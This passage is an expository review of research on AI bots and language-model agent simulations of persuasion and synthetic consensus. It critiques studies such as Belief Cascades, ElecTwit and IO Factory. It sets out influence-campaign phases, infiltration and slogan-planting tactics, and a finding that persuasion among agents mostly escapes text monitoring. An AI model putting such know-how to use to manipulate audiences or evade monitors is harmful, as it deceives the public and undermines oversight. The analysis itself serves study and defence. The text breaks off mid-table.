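*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) draws on an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which adaptive bots ran influence campaigns on a mock platform. The bots used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to repeat whatever earns a reward. All 225 recruits consented to take part in the social media study, but only 86 used the platform actively and 32 came back daily. The paper uses the data to study how well people and software can detect the bots, so it doesn't estimate how much the bots changed people's opinions.

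A single bot can make a feed look more unanimous by changing whom people follow. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes an experimental network with one bot that promoted accurate beliefs. People followed the bot and also tended to follow other humans whose views were closer to the bot's. The agreement they then saw came partly from real people, but the bot had influenced which people they saw. An operator promoting a falsehood might hope for the same effect, though accurate claims may be easier to spread.

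In the same experiment, 51% of people in the network with the bot later reported having interacted with one. The paper concludes that the bot remained influential even though many people recognized it. But 22% of the control group reported one too, so some of the 51% were probably guessing. The effect was also averaged across everybody, so it doesn't show that the bot influenced the people who recognized it.

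Experiments without AI accounts give some idea of how exposure to a few opinions can affect people. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), people who read three messages from peers changed their views only slightly, toward more balanced positions on average. *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information on social media* (2025) found a larger collective effect when researchers promoted opinions of unknown origin. When they promoted the second most popular opinion, it overtook the most popular one in 70% of cases. If two opinions start out close in popularity, a small push can reverse their order, and later readers then see a lead that real people helped to create.

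### Strangers and friends

These group experiments all put people among strangers rather than friends or colleagues, and strangers have little to offer in return for conformity. The description game paired anonymous players at random, each person in the grid took part in one step and left, and Lee and Lee's participants were alone with three agents they would never meet again. In Lee and Lee's experiment, people who described themselves as more easily influenced by others trusted the agents more but did not change their opinions more.

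Familiarity could make synthetic consensus stronger or weaker. The shopkeeper may want to keep the approval of an account that has spent a year chatting with people on the neighbourhood forum, but she has no such reason to care about a new account's approval. She also has neighbours she really knows. If one of them told her in the shop that deliveries on his street had been a nightmare, he would be an ally against the five accounts and the only real witness she had heard from.

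## How persuasion is simulated in networks of AI agents

Several of the group experiments ran each version only once, because every run needed a new group of people. In a simulated network, all the users are language-model agents, so researchers can run the same network thousands of times, change one thing between runs, and log every post that every agent saw. But researchers also have to define the simulated users, and some apparent findings turn out to be things they built into those definitions. This problem is separate from whether the results carry over to people.

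*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) is a useful case to work through because its researchers, at UCLA and Salesforce, published their rules and prompts in detail.

### One round, step by step

The simulation starts with a graph, which is a map of who sees whose posts. The researchers took five graphs from a public collection of Twitter data and kept only the links between accounts. The graphs range from 18 to 42 accounts. Each account becomes an agent, and all agents in a run use the same language model. The most-followed account is the persuader, instructed to win the others over to a statement such as "Congestion pricing should be used to fund public transit in major cities". In half of the runs, a second persuader argues the opposite from a fairly distant part of the graph. The remaining agents are persuadees.

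The program calculates each persuadee's starting view as a number, based on its place in the graph. With one persuader, the accounts closest to it start out agreeing most. With two, each account starts out leaning toward the closer one. The program turns the number into a sentence in the agent's persona, such as "You somewhat agree with the statement". The rest of the persona describes the agent as a "social netizen" who browses and reacts according to its values, and gives it no age, job or history.

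The run then lasts ten rounds, each with the same steps:

1. Each persuader reads its feed and acts, usually by posting or commenting.
2. The program takes a snapshot of the site and gives every persuadee a feed of up to ten posts with recent replies. Posts by accounts the agent follows are always eligible, and other posts have a 30% chance. The ranking takes into account how recent a post is and how much engagement it has.
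3. Each persuadee writes out its reasoning and then chooses from nine actions: post, comment, repost, quote, like, report, follow, unfollow or do nothing.
4. The program measures each persuadee's view of the statement. The agent's persona then follows this latest view.

Because all persuadees read the same snapshot, none can react to another's post until the next round.

The simulations covered every combination of four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro), five graphs, 55 policy statements, one or two persuaders, and two random seeds, for a total of 4,400 runs.

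### Putting a number on an agent's view

To measure belief, the program asks a multiple-choice question with seven answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer before it gives one, and the researchers use these probabilities instead of the answer itself. If the answers are numbered from 0 to 6 and p₀ to p₆ are their probabilities, the belief is

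b = (0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + … + 6 × p₆) / 6

In an invented example, an agent gives 30% to "neutral" (3), 50% to "lean to agree" (4) and 20% to "somewhat agree" (5). Its belief is (0.9 + 2.0 + 1.0) / 6 = 0.65. After another round of posts, the probabilities are 10%, 50% and 40%, so its belief is (0.3 + 2.0 + 2.0) / 6 ≈ 0.72. The most likely answer is "lean to agree" both times, so recording only the answer would have missed the change. But a belief of 0.5 could mean that the agent is sure to answer "neutral", or that it is equally likely to give either of the two extreme answers.

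The researchers also asked each model the same questions without a persona or feed. The answers give the model prior, the view a model expresses before anyone tries to persuade it. The priors differed greatly by topic, averaging about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7 for cultural norms, such as whether children should always defer to their parents, and about 6 for social values, such as whether to abolish the death penalty.

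### One persuader

The table shows the share of persuadees whose belief moved at least 0.10 over the run toward the persuader, or toward the first persuader when there were two. One of the five graphs is much denser than the others, with 65% of all possible links compared with 10 to 26%.

| Model | One persuader, sparser graphs | One persuader, dense graph | Two persuaders, sparser graphs | Two persuaders, dense graph |
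|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 22% | 49% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 37% | 54% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 31% | 37% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 52% | 55% | 68% |

In the sparser graphs, most agents moved toward a lone persuader's position. The researchers conclude that one biased or compromised agent may be enough to shift a whole population of agents.

However, the persona sentences probably contribute to the rise in belief in the single-persuader runs. Since nobody opposes a lone persuader, the researchers gave persuadees only four stances in these runs, from "no strong opinion yet" to "strongly agree". A belief of 0.5 means "neutral" in the multiple-choice question but falls in the persona's range for "somewhat agree". An agent that answers "neutral" would therefore be told in the next round that it somewhat agrees, and would probably give a higher answer when asked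 again. With two persuaders, the ranges are symmetric and 0.5 stays neutral. Some of the rise might happen even if the persuader posted nothing, but the experiment has no runs without a persuader to show how much.

A smaller test gives better evidence that the persuader matters. The researchers reran four statements on two graphs with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, reversing the position in the persuader's opening post. With a lone persuader, the average belief of GPT-4.1 agents rose by 0.049 between the first and last rounds in the original version and fell by 0.107 in the reversed one. The average for GPT-4o agents rose by 0.056 in the original and 0.008 in the reversed version. On a 0 to 100 scale, the two versions differed by about 16 points for GPT-4.1 and 5 points for GPT-4o. Each version used only eight runs per model, so these estimates are rough.

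The effect of density is also uncertain. The researchers suggest that chatter drowns out a lone persuader in a dense network, whereas with two persuaders, its many links reinforce whichever side takes the lead. But in the single-persuader version of the dense graph, the formula for starting views put nearly all persuadees at "somewhat agree" or "strongly agree", so they had little room to rise by another 0.10. This ceiling could explain most of the drop, but not the opposite result with two persuaders, where starting views were centred on neutral. Still, all the evidence about high density comes from one graph, so something else about that graph could be responsible.

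### Two persuaders and the pull of the model prior

When two persuaders argued against each other, their efforts roughly cancelled out, and the agents' average views drifted close to the model prior, which is what the model would have said anyway. In the runs with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, cultural norms were the only topic on which the average view ended below neutral and the only one on which both models had disagreed to begin with.

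This is a serious problem for anyone using such a network to predict who will win a debate, because the result could depend more on which company trained the model than on either side's arguments. The model's own biases may also override a persona especially easily when the persona is only one sentence about the agent's stance.

Agents changed their views even when the averages were near the prior. With GPT-4o and two persuaders, 58% of persuadees started near neutral and then changed direction at least twice, about three times the share with one persuader. Some of that increase comes from the design, which starts more agents near neutral when there are two persuaders.

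### Influence that agents pass on

A persuadee can see a persuader's post directly or through another persuadee who reposts, quotes or rephrases it. The researchers counted both kinds of exposure and fitted an equation to see how well the counts predicted each agent's next change in belief.

With two persuaders, direct exposure to a persuader's posts predicted movement toward that persuader in all four models. Each extra post from the first persuader was associated with a rise of 0.0025 to 0.0055, and each extra post from the second with a fall of 0.0037 to 0.0069. Agents saw about 50 posts from each side during a run, so the researchers estimate that these changes add up to between 0.16 and 0.32, depending on the model and the side.

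Relayed posts mostly had weaker associations with belief change. Posts relayed from the second persuader predicted movement toward that persuader's side for all four models, while posts relayed from the first did so for only two. The result for the second persuader lost significance when the researchers controlled for the graph and topic, then regained it when they also controlled for the agent's previous belief. This is some evidence that agents with no instructions to persuade can pass persuasion on, but it is fairly fragile.

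These are associations, because the program did not randomly assign what each agent saw. Agents can follow and unfollow accounts, so an agent already moving toward the second persuader might follow others on that side and see more relayed posts as a result. The researchers also counted a relay only if the agent passing it on currently agreed with the persuader, so a high count could just mean that the neighbourhood already leaned that way. Hiding random relays from random agents would separate these explanations, which would be easy in a simulation.

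With a lone persuader, neither kind of exposure was consistently associated with belief. Perhaps nearly every agent saw so many of the persuader's posts that a few more made no difference. But one would also expect a weak association if much of the rise in belief came from the persona sentences.

### Changes that agents don't mention

Persuadees rarely wrote that they had changed their minds. They expressed a softer position in 12.4% of messages, an outright reversal in 0.18% and a harder position in 0.11%. The researchers conclude that monitoring text alone would miss much of the persuasion among agents.

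The agents' design helps explain why they don't mention changing their views. The persona presents an agent's current view as if the agent had always held it. An agent that moved from "neutral" to "somewhat agree" gets no reminder of the change, apart from any of its old posts that still appear in its feed. Agents given a record of their earlier views might be more open about changing them.

By the second or third round, 94% of persuadees' messages used at least one of the same broad persuasion principles as an earlier message from a persuader. A lot of overlap would occur by chance, even without imitation, because there are only six principles, such as authority and social proof, and one message can contain several. Some principles were also common in the persuaders' messages, with about three-quarters appealing to commitment and about half to social proof.

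### An election with 16 voters

*ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026) gave agents richer personas and an event to argue about. Two candidates campaigned among 16 voters on an imitation of Twitter, where all agents saw the same feed. Every agent had random scores on six political attitudes and five personality traits, and the two candidates had nearly opposite scores. Each simulated day had nine hourly turns, and voters could cast a vote at the end of the day. Agents kept diaries, which the program condensed into a long-term memory. Another agent wrote the news, including a scandal about the leading candidate on days 4 and 8.

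After 11 simulations, a separate language model tagged the agents' messages for 25 persuasion techniques. It assigned 125,254 tags to 43,037 posts and comments, about three per message. Appeals to credibility were the most common, with 18,126 tags. Bao had not told the agents to use any of these techniques, but two scheduled scandals probably gave them good reason to discuss credibility. The tags don't measure whether the messages won votes.

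The election results are weak evidence about which model persuades best. In six elections with the same voters, Gemini 2.5 Flash won all four of its elections, GPT-4.1-mini won two of four, and Claude 3.5 Haiku lost all four. Bao suggests that Gemini's superior abilities contributed to its wins. But in six elections with different randomly generated agents, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini won two each and tied the other two. One election belongs to both sets, so there were 11 simulations in total. Gemini's wins in the first set may be due more to that particular electorate than to its abilities.

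In the most memorable outcome, which nobody had planned, voters began to demand "ink", apparently meaning signed, written policy commitments. The slogan "no ink, no vote" spread until most messages were about it. The shared feed probably helped, since every agent saw the slogan whenever it checked the site. This might encourage an operator hoping to plant a slogan, though a real platform would show different posts to different users.

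### A campaign with a formula for persuasion

IO Factory is much larger and more explicit about its assumptions. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, simulated influence campaigns run by AI swarms. Three of the researchers, including Schroeder, also worked on the *Science* article about swarms. Simulated "civilians" are the audience, "operators" run the campaign's public accounts, and a hidden manager gives the operators private guidance. A campaign goes through ten phases:

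- Reconnaissance and narrative design, when operators study the population and draft messages without posting.
- Infrastructure, content production, laundering, integration and amplification, when they build up accounts, publish material, relay it through other accounts, bring it into ordinary conversations and repeat it widely.
- Absorption, adaptation and evaluation, when the campaign lets the material circulate, revises its guidance or returns to an earlier phase, and measures the results.

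Unlike in *Belief Cascades*, nobody asks a civilian what it thinks. Each civilian has a number from 0 to 10 for an attitude such as trust in public institutions. When it encounters a post, a language model acts as judge and rates how relevant, persuasive and clear in its position the post is. The program then calculates

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × personal weight × repetition × update rate × direction × judge's confidence

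In an example with invented values, persuasiveness is 0.6, trust is 0.5, the update rate is 0.1, confidence is 0.8, personal weight and repetition are both 1, and direction is −1. The change is then −0.024, so a civilian's trust in public institutions would fall from 6 to 5.976.

Olejnik and colleagues ran each campaign 13 times with 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators, and compared each run with a matching one that had no campaign. They measured the effect as directional lift, the extra movement in the campaign's direction.

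| Campaign's goal | Lift on the 0 to 10 scale | Exposures that changed the civilian's number |
|---|---|---|
| More support for eating insects | 0.132 | 29.3% |
| More trust in Russia | 0.130 | 33.5% |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 | 90.4% |

All three effects were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the formula makes this nearly inevitable because civilians' numbers move in the direction of any posts they encounter that the judge rates as relevant and persuasive. The researchers also chose the update rate, and doubling it would roughly double the lift. The 0.336, about 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale, therefore doesn't estimate how much a swarm would change opinion. Olejnik and colleagues say clearly that they aren't estimating real-world persuasion.

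The simulation is still useful for studying how a campaign spreads under these rules. About half of the civilians interacted with an operator's account, partly because there was one operator for every ten civilians. The insect and Russia campaigns ran together and had almost the same lift, yet Russia came up in 2.9% of civilians' measured posts and insects in only 1.0%. How often civilians discussed a campaign's topic would therefore have been a poor guide to its effect, even though the researchers knew exactly how persuasion worked in the simulation.

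They also completed a run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, which shows that the software can handle a population of that size. All the evidence about lift comes from the smaller runs.

### Older models without language

Researchers simulated manipulation on social networks long before language models could play the users. In a Salon article, computer scientist Filippo Menczer writes that his group compared the tactics of inauthentic accounts in a simulated network and found that infiltration, which means getting real users to follow these accounts, was by far the most effective.

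*Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) describes an early version of the group's model, in which simulated users follow simple rules and don't read or write any text. At each step, one user either posts a new item or reshares one from a short feed. Each item has a quality and a "fitness", which is how attractive it looks. When a user reshares, the chance of picking an item is proportional to its fitness, so if the feed contains items with fitness 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the user picks the last one half the time. For items from humans, fitness equals quality. Items from bots have zero quality but can look as attractive as the others, or more so.

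Lou and colleagues varied how many humans followed the bots, how attractive the bots' items were, and whether the bots targeted popular users. The average quality of information fell abruptly once each human followed about 1% of the bots, or ten bots out of 1,000. Beyond this point, making the bots' items more attractive hardly mattered. Targeting popular users reduced the damage, because the junk piled up in those users' feeds and fewer ordinary users followed the bots directly.

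An advantage of a model like this is that a reader can trace every result to a few rules. But its users have no opinions, so it measures the spread of bad information rather than persuasion. Menczer also writes that swarms can use infiltration to create synthetic consensus. That may well be true, but the 2019 model can't be used to test it because nothing in the model responds to apparent agreement.

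Language-model agents can consider what a claim says and who is making it before they accept it. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that beliefs spread further among such agents when the network consists of tight clusters than when its links are random. This pattern is typical of complex contagion, in which people adopt something only after several of their contacts have. In a cluster, an agent's contacts are also linked to one another, so the agent is more likely to hear the same claim from several of them.

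### Likes and planted accounts

The agents' instructions can also produce conformity directly. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80% of the agents privately opposed a policy but had instructions to share their thoughts "while fitting in". About 55 to 65% conformed, whether the group had 10 agents or 40. The researchers take this stability as a sign that the result is robust, but the agents could also have been following the instruction and paying little attention to the group.

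Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, tested what happens when agents vote on one another's posts. Each trial had 12 agents, balanced between support and opposition on a question such as whether platforms should label AI content. For six rounds, each agent wrote a short post, updated its stance, and liked, ignored or downvoted up to five posts by others. The researchers ran 448 trials with seven fairly small open models, and fixed their analysis plan before looking at the results.

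Agents that saw a feed of five posts ranked by likes used slightly more similar wording than agents that saw only the topic. On a scale where 0 means no shared vocabulary and 1 means the same vocabulary in the same proportions, the increase was about 0.01. This doesn't show that likes influenced them, because the comparison group saw no posts. Reading other agents' posts in any order might have had the same effect. Usman and Williamson propose adding an unranked feed to test this.

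More similar wording also didn't reliably mean more similar opinions. In each trial of this comparison, which had no planted accounts, the researchers designated one side of the debate and measured what share of the agents that started on that side were on it at the end. Across the four main models, that share was 3.9 percentage points lower with the feed than without it, but about 80% of the drop came from one model, Qwen 3.5 4B. The three larger models showed no clear effect.

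Other trials included planted accounts. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) reports that a single agent spreading a made-up claim convinced most of the nine honest agents. Less plausible claims were harder to spread, and adding fabricators did more damage. But more fabricators can also mean more messages, so this result doesn't show whether the number of sources itself matters.

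Usman and Williamson varied the number of planted accounts while holding exposure constant. Either one planted account or four taking turns pushed the same position. In each round after the first, each honest agent saw exactly one planted post alongside four ordinary ones, so both versions delivered 12 × 5 = 60 planted posts per trial.

Four accounts had no reliable advantage over one. On a stance scale from −3 to +3, four accounts moved agents 0.057 points further than one did in the main models and 0.040 points less in the larger models. Neither difference was statistically significant. On a 0 to 100 scale, the 95% interval for the difference in the main models is about −0.2 to 2 points, so a large advantage is unlikely in this setting.

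Measuring what the agents' posts meant was harder than counting exposures. In an earlier exploratory stage, Usman and Williamson used two language models to judge the stance of agents in a misinformation test. The two models' labels matched only 43.6% of the time and showed treatment effects in different directions. ElecTwit and IO Factory also use language models as judges, so their results could change with a different judge.

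Comparing one account with four is a limited test of synthetic consensus, because an agent never saw two planted posts in the same round, and the four ordinary posts beside each planted post could easily disagree with it. The shopkeeper on the neighbourhood forum read five traders' comments that all said the same thing. To simulate her situation, researchers would have to put several planted posts from different accounts in one feed and compare them with the same number of posts from a single account.

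## Whether simulated populations can stand in for people

Imagine a city council that wants to know whether a few coordinated accounts could turn a neighbourhood against a bus lane. Trying it on unsuspecting residents would be hard to defend, so the council runs the campaign on 1,000 language-model agents with local personas, and 150 of them change sides. To treat this as a warning about the residents, the council needs an argument like this:

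1. The agents write and act like the people who use the platform.
2. The agents change their views for the reasons people do.
3. So a campaign that sways the agents would sway the residents, and the council has found this out without exposing anyone to harm.

This substitution argument is correct that nobody was hurt, but the evidence for its two premises is much weaker. A simulation can still be useful for some purposes even if it is wrong about people in many ways.

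### Whether agents write and act like users

Human readers often can't tell a model's posts from a person's, but software usually can. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 simulations and found that in direct comparisons, models tend to write longer, politer and more articulate messages than people do. They also cite evidence that a model told to play a member of a group often produces an exaggerated stereotype.

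In *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, Ng, Carley and colleagues (2026) created personas, tweets and interactions for a network of bots run by language models, and compared it with data on real bots and real people. The simulated bots differed from both in their language and network structure.

In a simulated influence campaign, language models can stand in for the attackers more faithfully than for the audience, because the audience is made up of people. Someone planning a swarm today would run its accounts on language models, so a model playing one of those accounts is close to the real thing, though it may well differ from older scripted bots.

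A simulated audience also tends to be too uniform. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review by Wu and colleagues, in which most studies that assessed variation in agents' behaviour found less of it than among people. Too little variation can change how far an idea spreads, even if the agents match people on average. Suppose five neighbours each sign a petition once a certain number of the others have signed. If those numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first neighbour signs unprompted, the second follows, and eventually all five sign. If every neighbour waits for two others, the average is still 2, but nobody signs.

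### Whether agents change their views for the same reasons

Feng, Hitz and colleagues compared five language models with people in a paper in *npj Complexity* in November 2026. Век's *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes the method. The researchers took data from two earlier experiments, in which 277 people judged energy policies and 284 decided whether to switch to a messaging app. The tasks included information about other people, such as the share who supported a policy or how many friends already used the app. When the researchers gave the models similar tasks, the models overall needed fewer examples of other people's choices than people did before they made the same choice.

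Both the people and the models were answering structured questions, so the comparison doesn't show what either would do on a real platform. But another simulation, by Yang and colleagues (2024), had a similar result, according to Larooij and Törnberg's review. It examined the herd effect, in which early likes or dislikes influence later reactions to a post. The effect was stronger among agents than among people.

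If agents follow the crowd more readily than people do, the council's simulation probably exaggerates the effect synthetic consensus would have on people. Still, agents don't respond to every sign of a crowd. In Usman and Williamson's trials, four planted accounts had no reliable advantage over one.

Other differences could make agents harder to persuade than people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models prefer accurate information whatever persona they are given. An agent playing a conspiracy theorist might therefore reject a false rumour that a real conspiracy theorist would share. Agents' views can also drift toward the underlying model's prior regardless of what the two sides argue, as they did in *Belief Cascades*.

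Some of these errors inflate simulated effects and others shrink them, so researchers can't correct them with a single adjustment, such as halving every effect. A campaign that relied on apparent popularity might persuade agents more than it would persuade people, while one that relied on a false claim might persuade them less.

### What it takes to validate a simulation

A simulation with flawed agents could still make good predictions if the flaws didn't affect the question being studied. To find out, researchers have to validate the simulation, which means checking how well it represents the real world for its intended purpose. They can check whether the agents look realistic, whether the simulated population reproduces known patterns, or whether the simulation correctly predicts the effects of a new intervention. Only a record of correct predictions directly supports the argument that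 simulated populations can stand in for people.

Superficial realism is the easiest kind to achieve. An agent can write a post that sounds exactly like an annoyed shopkeeper without being affected by anything that would change a shopkeeper's mind. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) argues that the field has to go beyond plausible interaction and provide evidence about agents, mechanisms and aggregate outcomes.

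A simulation can match a known pattern among people even if the causes differ. For example, simulated users might split into two camps that rarely follow each other, much as people on Twitter do. The split could arise because the agents dislike hearing opposing views, or because they are willing to hear them but the feed rarely shows them any. Adding opposing posts to the feed would have little effect in the first case but could have a large one in the second.

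Language models add the problem of data leakage, because their training data probably includes many of the studies that described these patterns. A model trained on descriptions of echo chambers may produce one because the simulation resembles those descriptions. Larooij and Törnberg call this a serious risk for validation against well-known patterns. The same risk applies to validation against published experiments. Li and colleagues cite a study by Yeykelis and colleagues (2024) in which agents replicated 76% of experimental findings in marketing research. That result is less impressive if the model had seen the findings in training, or if most of them were easy to guess.

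### How 35 simulations were checked

Larooij and Törnberg searched for papers in March 2025 and kept those in which several language-model agents interacted and the aim was to simulate human social behaviour. They recorded the main and supporting methods that each paper used for validation:

| Method | Papers using it as a main method | Papers using it as a supporting method |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with well-known social patterns | 14 | 6 |
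| Judgment by people or language models | 12 | 2 |
| Comparison with human-generated data | 12 | 4 |
| Comparison with other simulations or models | 2 | 5 |
| Internal consistency | 1 | 3 |

(The middle column adds up to 41 because some papers had more than one main method.)

Of the 35 papers, 22 relied primarily on subjective assessments, such as whether a conversation seemed believable, and 15 of those used no other method. In some cases, another language model made the assessment. About half of the papers made some comparison with human-generated data, which Larooij and Törnberg see as progress over older simulations. But these comparisons often didn't test what the simulation was meant to study. For instance, some checked the style of the posts when the question was how people influence one another.

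Very little of this work concerns persuasion directly. Larooij and Törnberg classified only two of the 35 papers as modelling opinions or attitudes. One compared agents' positive or negative attitudes toward social media posts with those of real users. The other tested whether agents could tell which activities satisfy basic needs, such as eating when hungry. A few papers in other categories also tracked attitudes, including one that simulated political discussion on Twitter.

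Most of the papers also reported a single run, although the same model can respond differently each time. Larooij and Törnberg partly blame the cost. They estimate that a run with 100 agents and 100,000 calls to a model would have cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest option in June 2025 and $100 with GPT-4.1. Testing ten values of each of two settings, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 or $100,000, although the review gives the second figure as half a million. That is a lot of money for many research groups, but repetition is possible, since *Belief Cascades* reports 4,400 runs with smaller networks.

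One person coded all the papers in the review, so another reader might have classified some differently. The search also predates most of the 2026 simulations, some of which used many more runs.

### Screening changes to a platform

Defenders of simulation mostly make a more modest claim than the substitution argument. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues that simulations are already good enough for exploratory work such as pilot experiments. A pilot only has to help researchers decide what to test on people.

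Li and colleagues built a simulation to find out which changes to a Twitter feed would lead users to engage more with reliable news. Each agent had a name, age, gender and level of education, and ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In each of 20 steps, an agent received 40 real tweets and chose which to like, comment on or repost, and which accounts to follow. The program randomly assigned agents to an unmodified feed or to one of four interventions.

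| Feed | News engagements per step | News as a share of all engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 0.227 | 7.6% |
| Two added, under celebrities' names | 0.347 | 15.0% |
| Four added | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| Two added and moved near the top | 1.618 | 40.8% |

Li and colleagues compared the effect of the added posts with a field experiment by Yu and colleagues (2024), who changed YouTube's recommendations to show people more news. For both studies, Li and colleagues divided the increase in the share of engagement that went to news (or the share of viewing, for YouTube) by the increase in the share of the feed that was news. The ratio was 1.36 for people, 1.33 for agents with two added posts and 1.11 for agents with four.

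The match is less impressive than it looks, because a user who picked posts from the feed at random would score 1. If news became 5 points more common in the feed, it would also become 5 points more common among that user's picks. Only the part of the score above 1 reflects a preference for news, which is 0.36 for people and 0.33 or 0.11 for agents. The comparison is also between different platforms and different kinds of behaviour.

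Moving news up the feed had by far the largest effect, but no human result is available for comparison. The ratio there would be about 8. Li and colleagues warn that the size of the effect may be an artefact. With the unmodified feed, 70% of engagement went to the first three posts, and the top post did equally well whether or not it was news. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, whereas an agent receives all 40 posts in one long prompt, and models are known to treat the parts of a long prompt unequally. Researchers could separate the effect of feed rank from that of prompt position by keeping each post's displayed rank but shuffling the order in which the model reads the posts.

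A smaller problem is that Li and colleagues dropped the agents that never did anything, which reduced the total from 15,000 to 13,835. If each group started with 3,000, they dropped 18% of the group with the unmodified feed and 4 to 6% of each of the others. As with the deleted posts on r/ChangeMyView, the filter depends on something the treatment can change, in this case whether an agent does anything. Dropping the inactive agents probably makes the interventions look slightly weaker, because those agents would have lowered the average most in the unmodified group.

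Simulations could still be useful for screening. When human trials are expensive, a simulation that picks promising candidates more often than guesswork does saves money, even if its effect sizes are far off. Li and colleagues present their work as a way to narrow the options before human testing. But they measured engagement with news, and a simulation that predicts which posts people like might not predict which posts change their minds.

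### Agents modelled on real people

Personas based on real individuals could make agents less uniform and less stereotyped. Berjawi, Khatoun and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics*, copied networks of Twitter users who had discussed COVID-19 or the 2020 US election. They gave each agent traits extracted from one user's activity, such as emotional tone, stubbornness and influence. The agents ran on Mistral-7B, a small open model, and updated their opinions after seeing those of their neighbours.

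On a scale from −1 to 1, the agents' opinions were off by an average of 0.150 for COVID-19 and 0.121 for the election (about 7.5 and 6 points on a 0 to 100 scale). These errors were less than half those of the best older mathematical model. The traits contributed more to accuracy than memory or exposure to neighbours did.

Berjawi and colleagues inferred opinions from the sentiment of tweets. A furious tweet about people who refuse vaccines could count as negative even though its author strongly supports vaccination. They also tested how opinions would ordinarily develop. If most users' sentiment was fairly stable, agents with accurate traits could do well even if their opinions barely changed, and the result would reveal little about how they would react to a persuader.

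Interviews can give a fuller picture of a person. Berjawi and colleagues say Park and colleagues (2024) showed that agents based on interviews can reproduce individuals' attitudes with high precision. Larooij and Törnberg left this work out of their review because its agents did not influence one another. An agent may accurately reproduce the shopkeeper's worry about deliveries, but the council also needs to know whether five comments from strangers would change her mind.

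### Six reforms on an all-AI platform

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), by the same two researchers as the validation review, is a good test of how far a simulated result applies to real platforms. They built a platform whose users were all language models and tried six reforms aimed at problems such as partisan clustering and the concentration of attention on a few accounts. The reforms brought little improvement.

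This is evidence about the simulated platform, and it suggests that such problems may be hard to fix by adjusting a feed. It doesn't show that the reforms would fail on a real platform. According to Li and colleagues, the validation consisted of reproducing known social patterns. As the review points out, a simulation of this kind can show what could produce a pattern without showing what actually does.

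Failed reforms are especially hard to interpret in a simulation. Suppose a reform hides follower counts. If the agents never paid attention to them, hiding them would change nothing, even if real users rely on them heavily. The failure could therefore mean that the idea is bad or that the agents lack the human tendency it was meant to address.

Researchers who use a simulation to screen reforms will discover a false positive in the human trial, but a false negative may mean they never run the trial. A simulation that has not been tested against people is therefore safer for finding ideas to try than for ruling them out.

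### Uses that don't require humanlike agents

Researchers can check their measurement methods in simulations, where they can know the right answer in advance. They could simulate r/ChangeMyView with a fixed rate of persuasion, have some posters delete their posts, and see whether the Zurich researchers' analysis recovers the rate. In IO Factory, counting mentions of a topic failed this kind of check. A method that fails such a check deserves little trust on a real platform, though one that passes could still fail there.

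Simulations can also suggest hypotheses. Larooij and Törnberg think early theorizing may be the most productive use of simulations. Li and colleagues' result about celebrities' names is one such hypothesis, because no comparable human study exists.

Influence among agents that represent only themselves is also worth studying, because companies are putting more agents to work together. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* describes experiments by De Marzo and colleagues (2026) in which more capable models generally reached consensus in larger groups. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached consensus in a group of 1,000, the largest tested. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interacting agents develop shared biases whose strength and form vary with the number of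 agents, according to Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya's summary, *Group size effects in multi-agent large language model (AI) systems* (2026). A simulation that works with 12 agents may therefore behave differently with 10,000.

Feng and colleagues also used agents this way, running 155,520 simulations on 18 real friendship networks of American teenagers with some of the people replaced by AI agents. The more agents there were, the further a behaviour spread. The agents stood for AI users, while the human members followed estimates from human data. The result depends on a mathematical model of how choices spread and on the assumption that people would respond to AI users as they do to friends.

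### Testing people and agents side by side

To test the substitution argument directly, researchers could run the same experiment on people and agents. The people would consent to take part and use a mock forum. For the bus lane, researchers could randomly assign each person to see no comments about deliveries, five comments from one account, the same five comments from five accounts, or the comments from five accounts plus an honest objection from a sixth account. Each agent would have a persona based on one participant's earlier answers and would see the same feed as that participant. Both people and agents would rate the bus lane from 0 to 100 before and after seeing the feed.

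As a strong test for future work, Li and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the agents' results before collecting the human ones. This order prevents data leakage and stops researchers from adjusting the prompts until the agents match the human results.

Recruiting the human participants would be affordable. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 600 people per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points between two conditions. The four conditions would need about 2,400 people in total, or fewer if the analysis adjusts for initial ratings.

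One such experiment could expose a bad simulation but couldn't establish a good one, since the agents might be right by luck. Researchers would need to repeat it with many interventions, including some that they expect to fail. They would also need to decide what counts as success. In this invented example, each number is an effect in points:

| Intervention | People | Simulation A | Simulation B |
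|---|---|---|---|
| Five comments from one account | 1 | 6 | 3 |
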